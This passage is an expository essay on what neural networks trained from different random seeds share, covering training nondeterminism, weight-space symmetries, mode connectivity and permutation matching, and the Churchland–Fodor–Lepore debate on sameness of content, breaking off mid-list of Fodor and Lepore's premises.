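# Random seeds and learned content: what neural networks share when only their initialisation differs

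## What changes when only the random seed changes

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made of many small, similar parts, each with a few adjustable numbers. Training nearly always starts these numbers at random values, then sets them by repeated correction on examples. Two networks trained with the same design and examples but different random starts will end up with different numbers, though they will usually do much the same job about equally well. Engineers who want reproducible results care about what such networks have in common, as do philosophers who want to know what the inside of a network can explain.

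### Units, weights and training

The parts are called units. A unit takes in some numbers $x_1, \dots, x_n$, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with one further number, the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed function $f$:

$$a = f(w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

The result $a$ is the unit's activation. Units are arranged in layers. The input layer holds the numbers that describe a case, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and the output layer holds the answer. Hidden layers lie in between, and nobody prescribes what their activations should be. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams pointed out in their book chapter *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* that a network without hidden units has no internal representation and can use only the coding that the outside world supplies.

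For each input, the activations of a hidden layer with $n$ units form a vector, which is a point in an $n$-dimensional activation space. The distances between the points for different inputs make up the layer's representational geometry.

The weights and biases together are the network's parameters; write $\theta$ for the whole list. Training needs a loss $\ell(\theta)$, a number that grows as the outputs depart from the desired ones. Gradient descent works out, for every parameter, how the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly, and then moves all of them a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

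$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \nabla \ell(\theta_t)$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Back-propagation, which *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) popularised, computes these slopes for hidden layers too. In practice each step uses only a small batch of examples, and one pass through all the batches is an epoch.

A network's initialisation is the set of values its weights have before training. These values are random so that hidden units start out different. If two hidden units began with identical incoming and outgoing weights, they would receive identical corrections at every step and stay identical, so the network would in effect have one unit where it should have two.

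### Where the randomness comes in

A seed is the starting value from which a computer's deterministic generator produces random numbers. According to *We need to talk about random seeds* (Bethard, 2022), the seed typically controls a network's initial parameters, and often also which examples go into each batch and which units dropout turns off. Dropout sets the outputs of randomly chosen units to zero during training to guard against overfitting, which means fitting the training examples so closely that performance on new ones suffers. *Quantifying Inherent Randomness in Machine Learning Algorithms* (2022) compares dropout to training many different architectures in parallel. For image classifiers, data augmentation adds further randomness by randomly cropping and mirroring the training pictures.

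Hardware adds randomness that no seed controls. Graphics processors (GPUs) split a long sum into pieces and can combine them in a different order each time. Because a computer rounds as it adds, the last digits of the total vary with the order. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, found an output difference of 0.003% in one test of cuDNN, a low-level library for GPUs; preventing this variation slowed training by about 15%. Such small differences can grow during training. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) reports that, with every other source of randomness eliminated, repeated runs on an ordinary processor gave identical predictions, while on a GPU the weights diverged within 100 steps. *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets* (2020) describes runs that had the same initial values and the same batches but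 produced different networks. This is why Bethard warns that fixing the seed does not guarantee replication.

This section compares retrained networks, which have the same architecture and training data and whose runs differ only in the random seed. The difference of most interest here is the initialisation, which the seed determines. Data order, dropout and hardware are mostly nuisance variables that a careful experiment keeps fixed.

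For some purposes, it matters little whether the initialisation or another source of randomness varies. Summers and Dinneen trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, 100 times for each source of randomness, with the other sources fixed. Two trained networks disagreed on an average of 10.7% of the test images when only the initialisation varied, 10.6% when only the data order varied, and 10.5% when only cuDNN varied. Varying everything at once also gave 10.7%, so the effects did not add up as one would expect. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, found the same with 4,000 runs per condition, but only for long training. After 64 epochs, the standard deviation in accuracy was 0.158% when only the initialisation varied and 0.160% when everything did. After 4 epochs, the two figures were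 0.38% and 0.45%.

Some experiments disagree. In *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, fixing the initialisation reduced disagreement between runs in most settings, while fixing the data order alone did not seem to. Jordan cites further studies that rank the sources of randomness in conflicting orders. The finding that these sources have equal effects therefore looks solid for small image classifiers trained to convergence, but it would be rash to assume it holds elsewhere.

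### Three networks that compute exclusive-or

A toy example shows the possible differences. The exclusive-or function outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and a network can compute it with two hidden units and one output unit, using nine parameters in all. The three networks below are handmade. They illustrate two solutions that training could reach, plus a relabelled copy of one of them. Gradient descent could not have produced these networks directly, because their units jump from 0 to 1 and have no slope for it to follow.

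Let $\text{step}(z)$ be 1 if $z$ exceeds 0, and 0 otherwise.

- **Network A:** $h_1 = \text{step}(x_1 + x_2 - 0.5)$, $h_2 = \text{step}(x_1 + x_2 - 1.5)$, $y = \text{step}(h_1 - h_2 - 0.5)$
- **Network A′:** $h_1 = \text{step}(x_1 + x_2 - 1.5)$, $h_2 = \text{step}(x_1 + x_2 - 0.5)$, $y = \text{step}(h_2 - h_1 - 0.5)$
- **Network B:** $h_1 = \text{step}(x_1 - x_2 - 0.5)$, $h_2 = \text{step}(x_2 - x_1 - 0.5)$, $y = \text{step}(h_1 + h_2 - 0.5)$

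| Input $(x_1, x_2)$ | Hidden state of A | Hidden state of A′ | Hidden state of B | Output $y$ of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 01 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| 10 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 11 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 0 |

In A, the first hidden unit turns on when at least one input is on, and the second turns on when both are. The output unit turns on when at least one input is on, but not both. A′ is A with its hidden units swapped, along with their connections, so its parameter list and hidden vectors differ from A's only in the order of their entries. Such a change is called a symmetry because it leaves the input-output function unchanged.

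In B, one hidden unit detects "first input on, second off", the other detects the reverse, and the output unit fires if either does. A's hidden layer maps the inputs 01 and 10 to the same point, so its output doesn't show which input was on. B's hidden layer keeps 01 and 10 apart and maps 00 and 11 to the same point. The distance between the points for 01 and 10 is therefore 0 in A and A′ but $\sqrt{2}$ in B, and swapping units cannot turn one pattern of distances into the other.

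A and B also differ on some inputs outside the four. For the pair (0.4, 0.4), A outputs 1 and B outputs 0. A and A′, by contrast, agree on every input.

### How small a difference is enough

In *Back Propagation is Sensitive to Initial Conditions* (1990), Kolen and Pollack trained networks of this size on exclusive-or, with smooth units in place of steps. They held seven of the nine starting weights fixed, varied the other two over a grid of 200 by 200 values, and mapped how long each of the 40,000 runs took to learn. The borders between quick learning and failure were ragged, and enlarging a complex region revealed more complexity. For the simpler function "or", they also sorted the finished networks by the signs of their nine weights, and found that two starting points arbitrarily close together could lead to quite different final networks. They admitted that comparing signs is a crude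 method. A and A′ have opposite signs on their output weights, so it would count them as two solutions.

Modern networks behave in much the same way. Summers and Dinneen changed one weight in the first layer of their classifier by the smallest amount that 32-bit arithmetic allows, roughly $5 \cdot 10^{-10}$ in their example. Three epochs later, the altered network had an accuracy of 41.27% and the original 30.85%. Both finished near 90%. Jordan multiplied a single random weight by 1.001 at the start and trained for 128 epochs. The altered and unaltered networks then disagreed on 5.14% of test images, against 5.19% for networks with entirely different seeds. In a long enough run, any change to the weights, however small, makes networks diverge nearly as much as different seeds would, which is probably why the separate sources of randomness all seem to have equal effects.

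That leaves open when a run is most sensitive, and whether the diverged networks differ in more than the labelling of their units. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) addressed both questions in *The Butterfly Effect*. They trained a network up to some time $t$, made two copies, and slightly disturbed the weights of one. Then they trained both to the end with the same batches in the same order, the same augmentations and deterministic hardware settings. Without a disturbance, the two copies ended up identical, so any difference at the end must come from the disturbance. Their main test case was ResNet-20, a 20-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10.

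There were two kinds of disturbance. One was a single extra gradient step on a fresh batch, in a direction training might well have taken, rescaled to a chosen size. The other was Gaussian noise, which pointed in no particular direction. The size is relative to the scale of the weights at initialisation.

To measure how far the copies had drifted apart, Kwok and colleagues used four quantities. The simplest is the straight-line distance between the two parameter lists, $\|\theta - \theta'\|$. Next comes the loss barrier. Walk in a straight line from one set of parameters to the other, and record how far the loss rises above what one would get by interpolating between the losses at the two ends:

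$$\max_{0 \le \alpha \le 1} \; \ell(\alpha\theta + (1-\alpha)\theta') - \alpha\,\ell(\theta) - (1-\alpha)\,\ell(\theta')$$

A barrier near zero suggests that the two networks lie in the same valley of the loss, while a high barrier means they lie in separate valleys.

There can be a barrier even between two networks that differ only by a swap of hidden units, as A and A′ do. Averaging their parameters cancels the two output weights, so the network halfway between them outputs 0 for every input and gets two of the four cases wrong. The third quantity is therefore the barrier that remains after an algorithm has reordered one network's hidden units to match the other's as closely as it can. Reordering removes the barrier between A and A′ completely, but not the one between A and B. With or without the swap, the network halfway between A and B copies one of the inputs and gets two cases wrong.

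The fourth quantity, angular CKA (centred kernel alignment), compares the two networks' activations rather than their parameters. It measures how differently the networks arrange the same set of inputs in a late layer, as an angle from 0 (the same arrangement) to $\pi/2$ (dissimilar).

At initialisation, disturbing the weights by 0.01% of their initial scale reliably produced large barriers. A disturbance of that scale to a single weight did too, even though it is far below the noise that GPUs add by themselves. The same disturbances had much less effect when applied just 0.5% of the way through training, and past the halfway point only disturbances of about 10% of the initial scale left any barrier. Training was more stable with a wider and shallower network, and with a longer warm-up, the opening phase in which the learning rate climbs from a low value. Even combining these changes did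 not remove the barriers caused by disturbances at initialisation.

Reordering the hidden units did not lower the barriers. Kwok and colleagues infer that the copies had come to differ in function, more like A and B than like A and A′. This inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because the matching algorithm finds a good ordering but not necessarily the best one. In support, they note that the same algorithm does lower barriers somewhat between networks with different initialisations, which might be expected to be harder to match. Angular CKA also rose with earlier and larger disturbances, which reordering alone could not cause.

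How early the critical period ends depends on what one measures. Summers and Dinneen trained networks identically for the first 50 of 500 epochs and only then introduced randomness, and the final accuracies still varied nearly as much as before. This is compatible with the result from Kwok and colleagues, who perturbed training only once, whereas Summers and Dinneen added fresh noise at every later step. Whether two networks end up in the same valley depends on how early they start to diverge, but even networks in the same valley can classify individual pictures differently.

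Disturbances affect a network far less once it has had some training. When Kwok and colleagues took a fully trained image classifier and trained it further on a related set of pictures, disturbances of up to 1% left barriers of practically zero. Results for the language model BERT were less consistent, and on two of the tasks they tried, the copy with the longest prior training had the largest barriers.

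Language models can also be sensitive to small changes well after training begins. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, disturbed a model of 76.8 million parameters at different points in a run of 5,000 steps. A change of $10^{-5}$ at step 2,000 altered 35.7% of its top-ranked next-word predictions within 200 steps, though the loss barely changed. After 1,000 steps, disturbances made at step 2,000 had led to about 27% disagreement, compared with only 1 to 1.5% for those made at step 4,000. With two other seeds, the sensitive point came at step 1,500 or 3,500. In all three runs, the less sensitive point came later, so training does seem to become more stable, but not at a fixed step. The effect was much weaker in a model of about 1.5 billion parameters, with 2.3% disagreement, so it is hard to say what happens at larger scales.

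In a system that is chaotic in the mathematical sense, nearby starting points at first separate exponentially fast. Kwok and colleagues looked for exponential growth in the distance between their copies and did not find it. However, *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (2026) reports a positive local Lyapunov exponent, the usual sign of exponential separation, for nearly all starting points at the learning rate where training was fastest. *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes* (2025) describes a regime of large steps in which the outcome of training depends on the starting point in a fractal pattern. *Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility* (2025) goes further and argues that the set of starting points leading to one outcome can be riddled with points leading to another, but the argument rests on a model with four weights. The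 word "chaos" fits some of these settings better than others, but training is sensitive to its starting point in practice whether or not the word applies.

### Four things that may be the same or different

Two runs can agree or differ in their parameters, representations, algorithms and behaviour. A and A′ differ only in their parameters and in which unit does which job. A and B differ in their parameters, representations and algorithms, but give the same answer to all four inputs.

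A and B both output 0 when both inputs are on, but their hidden states differ. The input 11 puts B's hidden layer at (0, 0) and A's at (1, 1), and the output unit stays off in both networks. When a behaviour is common to every run but the hidden state is not, philosophers disagree about whether the hidden state explains the behaviour or only how a particular network comes to show it. One of them, Marco Facchin, uses the variation between retrained networks to argue against explaining behaviour by the mathematical contents a network has learned.

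## When two different sets of weights are the same network

Retrained networks can differ only in their parameters, as A and A′ do. Such differences don't support an argument like Facchin's, because they are only differences in how the network is written down. The question is how much of the difference between real runs is of this kind.

### Changes that leave every output alone

The order of the units in a hidden layer is arbitrary. Suppose a layer computes $z = f(Wx + b)$, where each row of the matrix $W$ holds one unit's incoming weights, and the next layer multiplies $z$ by a matrix $V$. Let $P$ be a permutation matrix, which reorders the entries of a vector. Now replace $W$, $b$ and $V$ by $PW$, $Pb$ and $VP^\top$. Since $f$ acts on each unit separately, reordering before applying it gives the same result as reordering afterwards, and the two reorderings cancel:

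$$VP^\top f(PWx + Pb) = VP^\top P f(Wx + b) = V f(Wx + b)$$

*Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) credits Robert Hecht-Nielsen with noting this symmetry in 1990. A layer of $n$ units has $n!$ orderings, which for 512 units is about $10^{1166}$. By the paper's count, a network with three such layers has more than $10^{3498}$ equivalent parameter lists, and the image classifier ResNet-50 has about $10^{55109}$. Only the seed determines which of these copies a run reaches.

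Other symmetries depend on the function $f$. The most common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs $\max(0, z)$. For any $c$ above 0, $\max(0, cz) = c\max(0, z)$, so multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by $c$ and dividing its outgoing weights by $c$ changes nothing downstream. Because $c$ can be any positive number, the equivalent parameter lists form a continuous family, and two of them can be arbitrarily far apart. The straight-line distance between two parameter lists is therefore a poor guide to how different two ReLU networks are. Training often narrows the choice of $c$, because engineers usually add a penalty on large weights, which is smallest when a unit's incoming and outgoing weights are in balance.

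Tanh units have a different symmetry. Since $\tanh(-z) = -\tanh(z)$, flipping the signs of a unit's bias and all its incoming and outgoing weights doesn't change the network's output. With $n$ units there are $2^n$ ways to choose the signs and $n!$ ways to order the units, which gives $2^n n!$ equivalent sets of weights.

Héctor Sussmann proved in 1992 that, for a network with one hidden layer of tanh units and a linear output, reordering the hidden units and flipping their signs are the only changes to the weights that keep the output the same for every input. This holds if the network has no redundant units, meaning that every hidden unit has a non-zero outgoing weight and responds to the input, and no two units compute the same value up to sign. These conditions are needed because otherwise other changes can also preserve the output. For example, a unit with an outgoing weight of zero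 can have any incoming weights, and two duplicate units can divide their combined outgoing weight in any proportion.

Both the choice of tanh and the words "every possible input" matter. Ainsworth and colleagues built two small ReLU networks that classify points in the square where $x_1$ and $x_2$ run from −1 to 1. A point counts as positive if $x_1 < 0$ and $x_2 > 0$. Each network has two hidden layers of two units. One network checks $x_2$ in its first hidden layer while passing $x_1$ along, and checks $x_1$ in its second. The other does the same two jobs in the opposite order. Multiplying out the weights shows that, inside the square, both compute exactly

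$$-\max(0, x_1) - \max(0, -x_2)$$

No reordering or rescaling of units turns one of these networks into the other, and their outputs can differ outside the square. At the point (2, 0), one outputs −1 and the other −2. So two networks can give the same outputs on all the data they will ever receive and still not be the same network written in two ways.

### Averaging a network with its own copy

Engineers noticed the practical consequences when they tried to average the weights of networks. Halfway between A and A′, the output weights cancel, so the network outputs 0 for every input even though A and A′ both work perfectly.

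At a fraction $\alpha$ of the way from A to A′, the output weights are $1-2\alpha$ and $-(1-2\alpha)$. For the input 01, only the first hidden unit is on in the first half of the path, so the output unit turns on only if $1 - 2\alpha$ exceeds 0.5. The network therefore starts to fail a quarter of the way along and recovers only at three quarters. Reordering the hidden units before interpolating removes the problem for A′ but cannot help with B, because each hidden unit in A gives its two inputs weights of the same sign and each one in B gives them opposite signs.

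Two trained networks are linearly mode connected if the loss barrier on the straight line between them is close to zero. (A "mode" here is a solution found by training.) Separately trained networks usually aren't linearly mode connected, but in 2018 two groups independently found *curved* paths of nearly constant loss between them. In *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021) proposed that the barriers on the straight lines come mostly from reordering, as with A and A′. They conjectured that, after accounting for reorderings, there will likely be no barrier between two solutions found by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the ordinary kind of training with random batches.

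At the time this was a bold guess. According to Ainsworth and colleagues, the main evidence was a statistical test that could not distinguish the barriers between separate runs from those between randomly shuffled copies of one run. They object, rightly, that the test would give the same result if every pair of networks had a barrier between them, whether or not the two were copies. To confirm the guess, one has to find the reordering and check that it removes the barrier.

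### Matching the units of two runs

*Git Re-Basin* gives three ways of looking for it. The most intuitive is to match activations: show both networks the same examples and pair up the units that respond most alike. For each layer, this means choosing the permutation $P$ that minimises

$$\sum_i \| z_i^{A} - P z_i^{B} \|^2$$

where $z_i^A$ and $z_i^B$ are the two networks' activation vectors for example $i$. This is the problem of assigning workers to jobs at the least total cost, and standard algorithms solve it exactly and fast.

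The weight-matching method needs no data. It looks for the reordering of the second network's units that brings its whole parameter list closest to the first network's. With this method, the best ordering for each layer depends on the others, because reordering one layer also reorders the incoming weights of the next. Ainsworth and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard with more than two layers of weights, so an efficient exact method is very unlikely to exist. Their approximate method finds the best ordering for one layer while holding the others fixed, then moves on to another, and stops when nothing changes. This took 3 seconds on a network with three layers of 512 units. In a few trials where they had shuffled a network themselves, the method recovered the exact shuffle.

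The slowest method trains the permutation to lower the loss of the network halfway between the two. It gave the best results, though by a fairly small margin.

On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, all three methods removed the barrier. On CIFAR-10, weight matching removed the barrier between two ResNet-20 networks only when Ainsworth and colleagues made the networks much wider than usual. On ImageNet, a far larger collection of photographs, matching cut the barrier between two ResNet-50 networks by 67%. Ainsworth and colleagues also report failures with narrow networks, networks early in training, some combinations of optimiser and learning rate, VGG networks on MNIST, and ConvNeXt, an architecture with unusually few permutation symmetries.

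A failed search for a good reordering is inconclusive, because one may still exist among the $10^{3498}$. Ainsworth and colleagues concede that the conjecture is "essentially impossible to disprove" for networks of realistic width. They could, however, refute the stronger idea that *any* two good solutions are connected. The two networks that check $x_1$ and $x_2$ in opposite orders are both perfect, but none of the four possible reorderings gives a clear path between them. Without reordering, the weights in both hidden layers cancel at the midpoint, and the network there outputs −1 whatever its input. So if the conjecture holds, it is because of the solutions that training tends to find.

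A barrier may also partly reflect damage done by averaging. If two matched units respond similarly but not identically, their average varies less than either of them, and over many layers the signal can fade. Before testing a merged network, Ainsworth and colleagues therefore recalculate the means and variances that some networks use to normalise their activations.

The absence of a barrier does not show that two networks compute the same function. On MNIST, averaging the weights of two matched networks produced a network with a lower test loss than either. Averaging two identical networks would have left the loss unchanged, so the matched networks must have computed different functions. Averaging presumably cancelled some of their separate errors.

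Later work has made width look more important and its role less simple. Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, note that earlier work had needed both a good permutation and a ResNet-20 at 32 times its usual width. They report that widening alone makes linear connectivity much more likely. In their account, each layer of the merged network outputs a weighted sum of the corresponding layers' outputs in its two parents. If that is right, a wide merged network can work well by containing both parents, even if few of their units match, and a barrier of zero is weaker evidence of sameness than it seemed in 2022. Zhan, Li and Wu (2025), in *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity*, studied ReLU networks with one hidden layer that learn to imitate a fixed "teacher" network. They found that the barrier left after permutation falls,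 rises and then falls again as width grows.

Another doubt is whether one common order can connect all runs at once, even if some reordering connects every pair. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) points out that earlier evidence supported only the pairwise claim. Its experiments with three networks at a time found barriers that decrease with width, so a common order may exist for very wide networks. It also found that a single permutation aligns two runs at each step along their training, which suggests that the matching reflects something stable about the pair. The matching method may also matter. According to the summary in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025), *Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching* (2024) argues that weight matching carries over from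 pair to pair better than trained permutations do, because it lines up the dominant directions of the weight matrices instead of fitting the loss around one midpoint. *Git Re-Basin* merges many networks by repeatedly matching one network to the average of the rest. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) objects that the average of unmatched networks is usually a bad network and therefore a poor target, and merges networks in pairs instead.

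### Rotations, and the case of transformers

Permutations are only some of the changes that can be made to a transformer's weights without changing its outputs. Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, keep a running vector for each word or word fragment, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its result back to it. Before a layer reads the vector, a normalisation step rescales it to a standard length, and rotating a vector doesn't change its length. Rotating the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, therefore gives exactly the same outputs. With a little algebra, the same holds for the other common type of normalisation, which also subtracts the mean.

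Attention heads, the parts that move information between words, have still more freedom. A head uses two matrices, $W_Q$ and $W_K$, to decide how much one word attends to another, and the scores depend only on the product $W_Q W_K^\top$. For any invertible matrix $M$,

$$(W_Q M)(W_K M^{-\top})^\top = W_Q M M^{-1} W_K^\top = W_Q W_K^\top$$

so $W_Q$ and $W_K$ can look completely different in two networks whose heads do the same thing. Theus and colleagues deal with this by comparing only the products. The heads within a layer can also come in any order, since the layer adds up their results.

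They then trained small transformers from different seeds and measured the barrier on held-out data after various kinds of alignment. The image models and the GPT-2-style language models both had six layers. The residual stream had 256 dimensions in the image models and 512 in the language models.

| Alignment | Image model, CIFAR-10 | Image model, CIFAR-100 | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
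| Matching activations | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Matching weights | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Trained, permutations only | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Trained, with rotations | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

The methods in the last two rows differ only in whether they may rotate the residual stream or merely reorder it. For the image models, allowing rotation removes the clear barrier that remains with reordering alone. Training the alignment on the task's own loss doesn't train the second network any further, because it only selects among copies of that network that compute the same function. The rotation that weight matching found between two runs looked arbitrary, with its angles spread almost evenly around the circle, as one would expect if the seed picks the axes of the residual stream and nothing else depends on them. But the models are tiny by current standards, and the language models kept a barrier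 of 0.41 that nobody has explained.

*Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) shows how permutations and continuous symmetries interact in a simple network with no nonlinearity, which computes $W_2W_1x$ with invertible matrices. Any invertible $g$ gives an equivalent network with weights $W_2g^{-1}$ and $gW_1$. The matrices $g$ with positive determinant form one connected family and those with negative determinant form another, so the perfect solutions form two separate pieces. Swapping two hidden units reverses the sign of the determinant and moves a network from one piece to the other. After permuting the hidden units of one network if needed, a path of perfect solutions therefore connects any two, though the path may not be straight.

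According to *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (May 2026), the usual finding is that linear connectivity fails on the raw parameters but often appears once one allows for symmetries. The qualifier "often" is needed because the evidence comes mostly from small or very wide networks.

### The rainbow model

Guth, Ménard and colleagues (2023), in *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes*, treat each unit's incoming weights as a random draw from a distribution that belongs to the layer, rather than trying to pair units between runs. Two runs should share this distribution, but their units differ even after the best possible reordering, just as two opinion polls of the same population reach different people.

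To see what follows, take a first layer with $d$ units whose incoming weights are $w_1, \dots, w_d$, and look at the inner product of its activation vectors for two inputs $x$ and $x'$, scaled by the number of units:

$$\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} f(w_i \cdot x)\, f(w_i \cdot x')$$

This is an average over units, so by the law of large numbers it settles on a fixed value as $d$ grows, whichever units the seed drew. If two networks agree on all these inner products, they agree on all lengths and distances among their activation vectors, so one set of vectors must be a rotated copy of the other (reflections count as rotations here). The next layer in each run then receives the same arrangement of points in a different orientation, so its weights must be rotated to match. The rainbow model assumes that this rotation is the *only* way a layer's weights depend on the layers before it.

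The alignment works layer by layer. One runs the same inputs through the network and through a reference, in practice another, usually wide, trained network, which gives activation vectors $\hat\phi(x)$ and $\phi(x)$. One then looks for the rotation $\hat A$ that minimises the average of $\|\hat A\hat\phi(x) - \phi(x)\|^2$. This is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, and it has an exact solution: average the matrices $\phi(x)\hat\phi(x)^\top$ over the inputs, factor the result by singular value decomposition into $USV^\top$, and take $\hat A = UV^\top$. The next layer's weight matrix $W$, with one row for each of its $d$ units, has the covariance $W^\top W/d$, which records how strongly the weights vary in each direction across the whole population of units. After rotation it becomes

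$$\tilde C = \hat A \left(\tfrac{1}{d} W^\top W\right) \hat A^\top$$

and one can now compare it with the same quantity from other runs.

Guth and colleagues compared scattering networks trained on CIFAR-10. These are image classifiers in which fixed filters handle the spatial patterns and training sets only the weights that mix the channels. As the networks got wider, the mismatch between aligned activations from different runs shrank at every layer. In a smaller version with three hidden layers, the aligned covariances also converged. Most of the accuracy depended on about 30 of 128 directions, which different runs shared. For a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, the activations also converged in most layers, but in the last few the mismatch was still about as large as the activations themselves at the greatest width they tried.

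Agreement between the networks' statistics would mean little if those statistics left out what matters, so the researchers also used them to generate new networks. They estimated each layer's weight covariance from a single trained network with seven hidden layers, then drew random first-layer weights from a normal distribution with the first layer's covariance. Next, they found the rotation that aligned the new layer's activations with the trained network's, applied it to the second layer's covariance, and drew the second layer's weights. They repeated these steps up to the top of the network. No hidden unit in the result was a copy of a trained one. At the greatest width, the sampled network classified 85% of test images correctly, or 89% with a retrained output layer, compared with 92% for the original.

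The 89% accuracy is impressive, since most comparable methods without learned features stay below 83%, but Guth and colleagues cite one that reaches 90% on the same pictures. The result therefore shows that the covariances preserve most of the accuracy, but not that this accuracy requires them. On ImageNet, sampling weights from a normal distribution did not give an adequate model at the widths people use. Individual units there sometimes specialise in recognisable things, and covariance alone can't describe that specialisation. Guth and colleagues conclude that networks learn the same features whatever their initialisation, which is fair for wide scattering networks on CIFAR-10 but goes beyond the evidence for the other networks.

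They also followed the weights through training and found that the seed's effect never quite disappears. Training stretched the population of weights along a few important directions and hardly moved the units relative to each other, so undoing the stretching in the finished network practically recovered its random starting weights. The initialisation alone thus determines the rotation that a run will need. Ainsworth and colleagues report a supporting result from Benzing and colleagues (2022), that a permutation found at the end of training also connects the two networks as they were at the start. The random starting weights seem to determine which unit will do which job.

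This is hard to reconcile with Kwok and colleagues' finding that a tiny disturbance to ResNet-20 at initialisation led to a large barrier that reordering the units did not lower. If the starting weights determined everything, two nearly identical starts should have produced nearly identical networks. Width is the most likely explanation, since a narrow layer depends on a few units instead of averaging over many. Kwok and colleagues found that wider networks were more stable, but nobody seems to have run both experiments on the same networks.

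### What remains after alignment

Exact symmetries cannot explain all the differences between training runs. They preserve every answer a network gives, but in Summers and Dinneen's experiments, two image classifiers trained from different initialisations disagreed on about a tenth of the test pictures. No reordering, rescaling or rotation can turn one of those networks into the other, even if there is no loss barrier on the straight line between their weights.

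We can completely discount differences in the order of hidden units and attention heads, the scale of a ReLU unit, the sign of a tanh unit, the axes of a transformer's residual stream, and how an attention head's computation is split between $W_Q$ and $W_K$. These differences account for much of the raw distance between two parameter lists. A philosopher's or engineer's argument that depends on any of them is only about how the network's weights are written down.

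Two networks are clearly different if they carry out the same steps in a different order across their layers, or if they solve the problem with different hidden features, as A and B do. The barriers that persist in networks of ordinary width may also reflect real differences, or they may remain only because the search for a reordering failed.

The scatter that the rainbow model describes is harder to classify. Two wide networks with the same aligned covariances have different units, and swapping one set for the other changes some outputs, so the difference is not strictly one of notation. Yet a network can keep most of its accuracy when all its trained hidden units are replaced with random ones that have the right statistics. In such networks, two runs share properties of the layer as a whole, and a unit in one run may have no counterpart in the other.

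## Churchland, Fodor and Lepore on sameness of content across networks

Around 1990, when a network with 80 hidden units was considered large, philosophers were already arguing about what two networks can share if their units do not match. They were concerned with content, which is what a mental state or network state represents. Two people who both think that a dog is in the garden have thoughts with the same content, although their brains differ in almost every connection. The philosophers wanted to know what the two brains have in common that makes the content the same.

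The philosopher Paul Churchland proposed that the content of a network's state is its position in activation space. His critics Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore called this view state-space semantics. *Representation in Neural Networks* (Townsend, 2023) describes how Churchland first tied content to the axes of the space and later, in response to Fodor and Lepore's criticism, to the distances between points.

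### Content as a position along the axes

In Churchland's 1989 version, each axis of activation space stands for a property that matters to the task, and a unit's activation gives the degree to which that property is present. One of his examples is a colour space with three axes, each for light in a particular range of wavelengths. A colour's position along these axes makes it the colour it is.

In network A, the exclusive-or network from earlier, the axes would stand for "at least one input is on" and "both inputs are on". The state (1, 0) would then mean "one input is on, but not both". A′ has the same axes in the opposite order, so they match those of A once they are paired correctly. The axes of B stand for "only the first input is on" and "only the second input is on", and neither matches an axis of A. The state (0, 0) means "no input is on" in A, but in B it means "no input is on, or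 both are".

Shea (2003), in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*, calls this the microfeatural assumption, because it treats the content of a pattern as a compound of the small features that single units stand for. He objects that adding or removing one unit would change the content of every pattern in the layer. The features are also often jumbles of alternatives that correspond to no ordinary concept.

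NETtalk, a 1980s network that turned written English into speech sounds, had already given a reason to doubt that single units carry the content. The philosopher Patricia Churchland and the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski describe it in *Neural Representation and Neural Computation* (1990). The network had 309 units, 80 of them hidden, and 18,629 weights. For each of 79 pairings of a letter with a sound, such as "c" with the hard sound in "cat", Churchland and Sejnowski took the average activation of every hidden unit, which gave 79 points in an 80-dimensional space. Cluster analysis, which joins the nearest points into pairs and then the pairs into larger groups, separated all the vowels from all the consonants. The vowels were grouped by letter and the consonants mostly by sound, so that "p" and "b" were close together.

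Each new set of random starting weights produced a different network, and all of them performed about equally well, but "the detailed response properties of the individual units in the networks differed greatly". The arrangement of the vowels was the same in every network analysed, while that of the consonants varied more. Churchland and Sejnowski therefore asked how "the equivalence class of networks", rather than any single network, organised its knowledge of pronunciation. If content belonged to single units, it would change with the seed. The arrangement of the vowels did not change, so it was a better candidate for something that all the networks represented.

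### What Fodor and Lepore demanded

Fodor and Lepore set out their challenge in *Holism* (1992). One can reconstruct it in five premises:

1. People share thoughts. Communication and the explanation of one another's behaviour depend on it.
2. Two people share a thought only if they have mental states with the same content.
3. If content is a position in a space, two states have the same content only if they have the same position in the same space.
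4. Two spaces are the same only if their dimensions are the same, and since positions are supposed to give contents, the dimensions must have the same *meaning*.
5. Brains and networks differ in their number of units, their weights and their activations, so one cannot tell which dimensions have the same meaning by comparing them physically.

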